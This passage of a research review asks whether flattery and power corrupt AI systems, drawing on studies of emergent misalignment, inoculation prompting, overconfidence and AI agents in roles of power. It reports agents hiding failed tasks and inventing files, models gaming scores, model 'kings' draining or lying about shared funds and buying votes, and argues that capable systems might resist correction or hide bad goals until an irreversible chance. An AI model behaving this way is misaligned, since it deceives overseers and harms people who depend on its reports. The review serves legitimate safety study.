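what it gets on average = 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5

It accepts a task that it should refuse. If praise raised such estimates, it would therefore probably change what models do.

### How a narrow lesson can spread

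If praise harms a model through its self-image, the harm should spread to matters nobody praised. Language models sometimes generalise this widely from bad examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and harmless data in which the model expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on any of these sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

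One explanation is that the training changes something like the model's character. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument has learned that people who secretly sabotage code tend to be bad in other ways. Strengthening a general pattern of bad character may be the quickest way for training to make sabotage more likely. Vaugrante and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, that an internal "evil persona" underlies the spread.

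Other evidence suggests that a model's representation of itself is more fragmented. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that they could largely reproduce a learned behaviour, and the model's ability to describe it, by adding a single fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. The patterns for different tasks were independent of each other. If that holds generally, language models would differ from the general who starts overruling the treasurer, because praising a model's poems might raise its estimate of its poetry without changing its estimate of its tax advice.

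#### What an example implies about the learner

Tan and colleagues limited the spread by putting an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each bad example during training, then removing it when they tested the model. The models still wrote insecure code, but they gave far fewer malicious answers to other questions. The method also worked with harmless traits. A model trained on mathematics answers in capitalised Spanish normally learns to use both Spanish and capitals. When its training instructions said that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English, often still in capitals.

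The instruction had to describe the trait. One saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error worked, but a similar one saying only that the model wrote code for users did not. Tan and colleagues also think their method explains an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues, that insecure code did less damage to a model's wider behaviour when the training examples presented it as educational. The code was the same, but writing it no longer implied that the writer was malicious.

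Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad example less surprising. In the simplest case, where training adjusts only one number, learning to imitate an example pushes the model in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that it would have produced the example anyway. Suppose a model would normally sabotage code 5 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent when told that it is malicious. The push is then 0.95 without the instruction and 0.40 with it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

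This suggests that the effect of praise may depend on both the behaviour it follows and what it implies about the learner. "Well done, that's what I asked for" and "well done, you see what the experts miss" could follow the same answer and teach different things. But the explanation from surprise doesn't require a self-model, since the instruction may only tie the bad behaviour to a particular context. These models also learned by imitating examples rather than by earning rewards, so applying the result to approval is an extrapolation.

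The method has limits that support the simpler explanation. In two studies, the models kept the bad character, and the right context could still bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned in training to identify themselves as Hitler. One instruction during training largely prevented this, but reduced misaligned answers only from 11 to 6 per cent. A different instruction reduced them to 2 per cent, but they rose to 13 per cent with some prompts, and when the researchers repeated the training instruction, 90 per cent of answers identified the model as Hitler. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a related method tied bad behaviour to an invented word, and prompts that resembled the training instruction brought some of the behaviour back.

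Longer training may weaken the protection too. A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports this from preliminary experiments, including some on cheating. Its explanation is that training eventually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### Whether approval makes models overconfident

A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Models tend to be fairly well calibrated after they learn to predict text, and less so after developers train them further to be assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six models before and after this further training. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points.

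Human approval is one plausible cause of overconfidence in AI systems. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, regardless of their quality. Training on those scores would make a model sound more confident through reinforcement alone.

But models can become more overconfident without being rewarded with approval. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding verifiably correct answers to math problems also made overconfidence worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to scoring rules, because most standard tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help.

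Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and also states its confidence, *c*. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.6 whatever the model says about its confidence, so nothing discourages it from claiming certainty. Now subtract a penalty equal to the squared difference between *c* and the result:

average penalty = 0.6(1 − *c*)² + 0.4*c*²

The penalty is 0.40 if the model claims to be certain and 0.24, its minimum, if it says 60 per cent. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on small models and found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

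In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's wrong answer and for using confident language, and penalised it for contradicting the user. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on other questions rose from 9.7 to 10.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). The training was short and the model was small, so a larger effect is still possible. The experiment also trained the model to flatter users, so it did not test how the model responds to being flattered.

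Overconfident answers are weak evidence of an inflated self-model, because a model can learn a confident tone without representing anything about its own ability. Better evidence comes from comparing a model's confidence in the same answer when it is presented as the model's own and as the user's. The models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared to be theirs, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers assigned both right and wrong answers, so the models weren't just recognising their better work. However, a model may have learned that text in the assistant's part of a conversation is usually correct, which would be a belief about assistants in general rather than about itself.

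This kind of confidence could affect how a model treats later evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that the more confident Gemma was in its first choice, the less often it changed it. But that was confidence in a single answer, and a self-image would have to carry over to other answers.

### Testing whether praise inflates a self-model

The closest thing to a direct test is *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025). Chen, Peng and colleagues added short remarks to task prompts for older models, some encouraging ("Your correct answer is much appreciated!") and some critical ("I'll be angry if you make more mistakes."). Encouragement raised GPT-3.5's ratings of its own ability to do the tasks, and criticism lowered them.

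Encouragement also raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy on nine hard tasks from 56.6 to 60.0 per cent, so its higher self-ratings were not necessarily inflated. But criticism raised accuracy too, to 58.5 per cent, while lowering the self-ratings. This suggests that the ratings followed the tone of the remark more than the model's performance. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when it tested models' memory of where items had come from. Corrective feedback made the models less confident overall, whether or not they had got the particular item right.

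These effects came from text in the model's context, not from training. No published experiment seems to have tested whether praise during training lastingly raises a model's estimate of itself, or whether such an estimate then changes how it treats evidence and other people.

Researchers could run one with existing methods. They would start with several copies of one model and a set of conversations in which it answers questions on a single subject, such as history, and gets about half of them wrong. Every copy would train on the same questions and answers, and only the user's reaction would differ:

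- a neutral acknowledgement
- praise for the answer
- praise for the model's judgement in general
- equally warm praise for some other AI system

The praise would have to be in the text that the copies learn from, not just a higher score, and it should come after the answers. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that putting a compliment such as "you are never wrong" before each confident answer would make the confidence less surprising, and the model might end up less confident once the compliment was gone.

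The researchers would then test each copy in new conversations without praise, on subjects such as chemistry or tax that the training did not cover. They would ask it to predict both its own success and that of AI systems in general, since Blandfort and Pawar's results show how easily one can be mistaken for the other. They would also offer it tasks where failure has serious consequences, and have a reliable adviser disagree with it.

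Suppose that the copy praised for its judgement overrated itself in chemistry, took on tasks it should have refused and ignored good advice, while the other copies did not. The researchers would still need to lower its self-estimate, perhaps by showing it its real results, and see whether its decisions improved. If they did, praise would have done harm through self-image. If instead its self-ratings rose but its decisions stayed the same, praise would only have changed how it talked about itself. If all four copies became equally overconfident, the cause would be something in the training other than praise.

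The researchers would need to test the model's goals separately. A model that overrates its judgement may overrule a user because it believes he is mistaken, even if it still aims to help him. That test would need cases in which the model accepts that the user has the facts right and that he simply wants something different.

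## Whether the comparison with flattered rulers supports the worry about AI and power

People draw opposite conclusions about AI from the story of the flattered ruler. Some expect an AI system to become corrupt as it gains power, because kings do. Others think kings become corrupt because they are human, and that whatever corrupts them would not affect a machine.

### The two arguments

The worried argument has three premises:

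1. Feedback gets worse around the powerful, because people flatter them and hide bad news.
2. Worse feedback changes a learner for the worse.
3. A powerful AI system would still be learning from feedback.

Its conduct would therefore get worse as its power grew.

The reassuring argument has two:

1. Power corrupts people through vanity and through appetites that evolution gave them.
2. AI systems have neither.

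Power would therefore not corrupt an AI system.

The argument for worry concludes more than its premises support, because most of the evidence about flattery concerns judgement and confidence. Someone could accept all three premises and conclude only that a powerful system would make more mistakes. The argument against worry works only if power cannot corrupt in any other way. The ruler who counted seven victories instead of four went wrong because he believed his courtiers, without any vanity on his part.

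### Whether people and AI subordinates would report honestly

People flatter a chief executive because he can help or hurt them and because flattery works on him. An AI system that decided on loans or promotions could also help or hurt people, so they would have a reason to tell it whatever gets a good decision, whether or not they admired it. If compliments had no effect on its decisions, people would probably stop complimenting it and present the facts selectively instead. A manager who wanted a bigger budget would leave out the reasons against it. The system might then receive less praise than a king does but equally bad information.

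People might also object less, because they think the system knows better or because they could lose their jobs for objecting. But some people might be franker with a machine than with a boss who could take offence. Experiments with flattering chatbots don't settle this, because they test how people respond to flattery, not whether people would flatter a machine with power over them.

A powerful AI system might get many of its reports from other AI systems. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not properly complete, for example because a file-reading tool was broken. When the models could not open a file, they failed to mention it 62.5 per cent of the time on average. When the file they had to download did not exist, they made one up without disclosing it in 45 per cent of cases. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file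 too, but it consistently labelled it as synthetic, so none of these cases counted against it. When it could not open a file, however, it concealed this as often as the average model did.

Suppose a tenth of all tasks fail, and the agents report every success correctly but hide 62.5 per cent of the failures. Then

share of reported successes that were failures = 0.0625 / (0.9 + 0.0625) ≈ 6.5 per cent

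A boss who hears that a task succeeded can lower the chance of failure only from 10 per cent to 6.5.

Guo and colleagues also told three of the models not to guess and to report any problems. One model's rate of concealment fell from 77.5 to 30 per cent, and another's only from 83.3 to 50. The researchers compare the behaviour to employees lying to protect their image, but suspect it comes from training that favours answers that look complete. They did not vary how much power the user had. Subordinates might therefore conceal problems from an AI boss from the start, whether or not its power grew.

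Subordinates can also leave a boss uninformed because none of them checks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch nearly every case and to keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's program. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Stronger models did not always make worse teams, though. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

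The team members mostly kept to their own part of the work. They ran the whole sepsis program less often than a single agent did, and were more likely to ignore the problem, excuse it or leave it to somebody else when they noticed that the program was missing patients. Across the models, the single agent's advantage on this task averaged 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

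Neither fear nor flattery caused this, since in the basic set-up the programmers could not send the manager messages. Requiring them to report safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change anyone's work. The safety lead therefore had more power than the few counsellors whom Machiavelli advised princes to let speak frankly.

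AI subordinates seem to give some weight to rank itself. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. GPT-5 persuaded its partner 18.2 per cent of the time when it played the senior role and 15.7 per cent when it played the junior one. Models were also slightly more likely to comply with an unsafe request when it came from a superior. The requester's seniority raised the success rate of these requests by 6.1 percentage points in a small version of Llama 3.1 and by 1.6 in a large one, so more capable subordinates may be less deferential.

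A powerful AI system would therefore probably get poor information, though much of the problem would not come from its power. Power would still make the problem worse indirectly, because a system with more to run has to delegate more and can check less of the work itself.

### Whether a powerful system would still be learning

A king cannot stop learning from his courtiers, but developers can freeze a model's weights before they put it in charge of anything. After that, approval could not train new habits into the model, and bad reports could mislead it only through its context and stored notes, which developers can delete.

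Developers have reasons to keep training, however. Cursor already keeps training its programming model to improve the product. A system with fixed weights that ran a tax office or a power grid would gradually fall behind as laws and equipment changed. Its developers could reduce the risk from flattery by retraining it on records of what happened instead of on anyone's approval.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect a very capable system's goals to be stable even if training continues. An agent that plans ahead and wants something to happen next week has a reason to keep wanting it until then, because it is less likely to happen if the agent stops wanting it. He expects advanced systems to protect their goals in this way unless they have something like Approval Reward, his name for the human drive for approval. People, by contrast, often accept that their values will change and even welcome it.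 If he is right, an AI ruler's goals might drift less than a king's. But if its goals were wrong from the start, it would have the same reason to resist correction.

### Whether corruption by power is peculiar to humans

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known version of the reassuring argument in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they should overthrow corrupt rulers for the good of the tribe, and then to exploit power once they have it. Revolutionaries would do this without having secretly planned it, because ancestors who behaved the same way left more descendants.

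Yudkowsky concludes that people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so seems to benefit everyone, because this bias would make it seem beneficial whether or not it was. A machine without the bias would not need such a rule. He writes that a Friendly AI, meaning one with good goals, becoming corrupted by power would be "like it starting to bleed red blood", because the bias would not appear in its code by itself.

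Yudkowsky is talking about a well-designed system, so his argument does not reassure us about a badly designed one. He would also drop the rule only for a society of AIs whose estimates are well calibrated, and flattery threatens that calibration. Suppose false reports have convinced a system that 95 per cent of its decisions turn out well, when the true figure is 60 per cent. It will overestimate how much good it could do with more power, even if it has no desire for power. The rule he recommends for people would then suit the system too.

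His evolutionary explanation is also a guess that nobody has properly tested. Many hunter-gatherer bands stop any one member from dominating the rest, so our ancestors may have had few positions of power to exploit.

Ordinary learning could explain the same behaviour. A new official bends a rule, gains by it and suffers no penalty, so he bends another. This requires no special adaptation, only a tendency to do more of what is rewarded, and training gives AI systems that tendency. Cursor's model learned to send broken requests because doing so avoided low scores. If much of human corruption works this way, AI systems could become corrupt in the same way.

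Models might also pick up the habits of powerful people from human writing. Vijjini and colleagues found that training on people's preferences barely changed how much rank affected models, and they think most of the effect comes from the text that models learn from first. Their evidence is limited because the models they compared had already been trained to follow instructions, which could also have taught deference.

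### Models in the role of boss or king

Several experiments have put models in positions of power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent could take up to $30 a round. Whatever was left then doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Every $3 an agent took earned it $1, while every $3 left in the pool earned each of the four agents 75 cents. Each agent therefore gained a little by taking more, at a larger cost to the group.

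In some games one agent was a boss, who chose last after seeing what the others had taken. In others one agent was a king, who also chose last but could take everything left. In the final version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool and was free to lie. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king | With a king who could lie |
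|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greater freedom to take money cannot explain all of this, because the boss had the same $30 limit as everyone else. Poor arithmetic alone cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its pools collapsed within a round or two when there was a king. Of the 11 models Borah tested, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool going in every run with an honest king. GPT-4o had been notorious for flattering its users, so a model that flatters others is not necessarily greedy when it has power itself.

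Borah based the game on an experiment with people and reports that smaller models in the king's role took three to four times as much as human kings did. The comparison is rough because the people played only one round. Still, if this kind of abuse required evolved appetites, the models should have taken less than people.

Power does not always make models selfish, though. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) describes experiments with the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money with another. The models tended to split the money equally, giving more than people usually do, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave most of it away. Qwen kept more for itself. The models' training data probably includes a lot about this game and about fair division, so their generosity may not carry over to less familiar kinds of power.

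The rewards of office also matter. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents contribute tokens to a shared fund under an elected manager who could punish and reward them. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals, such as favours in return for votes, only when the manager's job carried a salary. With the salary, Qwen's rate of such offers more than doubled, and Claude, which already made many, made a few more. GPT-4o made none in either case. But the researchers told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so an agent that bought votes for a paid job was arguably following instructions. They also ran each set-up only five times and gave no margins of error.

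How a model behaved without power sometimes did not predict well how it would behave with power. Grok contributed to the fund in only 16 per cent of its turns when there was no manager, but groups with Grok as manager earned nearly as much as groups under Claude, the best manager.

### Drift, revealed dispositions and declining competence

In all these experiments, each model had the same weights whatever its role. As king, GPT-4o mini emptied the pool almost at once, so it must have had the disposition to do so before it had the role. The experiments show bad dispositions that power reveals, but they provide very little evidence about power-induced drift, in which the dispositions themselves change.

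A ruler's conduct can also get worse because he becomes less competent. He may rely on an old map of the border, or his realm may have outgrown his abilities. An AI system with fixed weights could similarly decline as its information went out of date. It might also do more harm without getting any worse, since a system that makes the wrong choice once in a hundred decisions does more damage running a country than a shop.

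Developers can separate these explanations better than historians can, because they can keep a copy of the system from before it gained power. Suppose an AI system that runs a government department starts diverting money to its own projects after five years. Its developers could put the old copy in charge of a realistic simulation of the department. If the old copy also diverts money, power probably revealed a disposition the system already had. If it doesn't, something has changed, though not necessarily because of power. To check whether power was the cause, the developers would need to test another copy that had trained for just as long in a minor job. If that copy also diverts money, the cause is something in the training other than power.

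If the problem were incompetence instead, the system would also make mistakes that did not serve its own projects, and better information would correct many of them.

However, the old copy might behave well only because the simulation gave it nothing worth misbehaving for. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes argues that a clever system with bad goals would stay obedient until it had a chance to do something irreversible, just as people who plan a coup don't talk about it beforehand. Developers could then mistake a hidden disposition for drift and might watch later versions more closely, even though the original was already unsafe.

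Stories about corrupt kings rarely show whether power changed a good man or gave a bad one his chance, since the two look the same from outside. If most corrupt rulers were bad to begin with, history gives less reason to fear that power would change a well-behaved AI system, but more reason to doubt that good behaviour in a minor role shows what a system is like.

### What a ruler without vanity would lack

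Byrnes points out that the drive for approval also restrains people, which counts against the reassuring argument that having no ego is an advantage. The drive makes people proud of following rules when nobody is watching and ready to punish those who break them. He loosely estimates that about 99 per cent of people have this motive, and he thinks institutions depend on it. A country can catch a few corrupt judges and police officers if nearly all the others are honest without being forced. He thinks no system of checks could cope if every official constantly looked for ways around the rules.

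An AI system without the drive would not be hurt by criticism or crave applause, but it would not be ashamed of stealing either. It could still seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Byrnes also thinks the human desire to dominate others comes mainly from a different drive, so removing vanity might not remove that desire even in a person.

The restraint is weakest, however, in the situation the old warnings describe. A king who cares what people think of him will hesitate to start an unjust war if his court would be appalled, but not if his court would cheer. The effect of imagined approval also depends on whose approval it is. One reader of the essay replied that he had deliberately begun imagining the approval of a fictional character instead of a real person's, and had started to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only one person's account of himself, but it suggests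 how a flattered ruler could still have a conscience and feel that what he wanted to do was right. An AI system without the drive would be at less of a disadvantage compared with such a ruler than compared with an ordinary official.

Current language models are a mixed case, because they may have picked up some shame as well as some vanity from imitating people.

### What the comparison adds for each channel

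If flattery corrupts through false information, the comparison strengthens the worry about AI and power. Advisers can mislead a ruler who isn't vain, and the same is true of a machine. The experiments with AI subordinates suggest that a system in charge of many others would often be told that all was well when it wasn't. This is a reason to expect a powerful AI system to make bad decisions, but not to expect its goals to change. The worry is smaller where the system can check results for itself.

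The comparison strengthens the worry about reinforcement only a little, because training experiments show directly that undeserved approval can reinforce a model's mistakes, which is better evidence than anything from royal courts. The comparison does add a prediction that as a system gained power, more of its raters would want something from it and so have a reason to approve of whatever it already favoured. Developers could avoid much of this problem, as a king could not, by never training a system on the approval of people it has power over.

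The comparison weakens the case for worrying that flattery corrupts an AI through its self-image, because the traditional story relies on a vain person with a lasting opinion of himself, and nobody has shown that praise gives a language model anything similar. The survey of chief executives covers people who probably already had that vulnerability.

A high rank can still make a model less responsive to others' judgements. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two models rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then decide whether to change their own. When the instructions described the models as equals, the stronger one moved towards its partner's rating 76 per cent of the time, but this fell to 37 per cent when the instructions called it the senior expert and team leader.

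This resembles a ruler who stops taking advice after his coronation, but the models were small and old, and ignoring a weaker partner may have been sensible. Barkett found in a pilot study that describing a model's credentials had little effect unless the instructions specified whose judgement should prevail, so the stronger model was probably following instructions. Deleting those instructions would remove the effect. But an AI system in a powerful post would probably have instructions telling it that it was in charge, and these might make it harder to correct even if nobody praised it.
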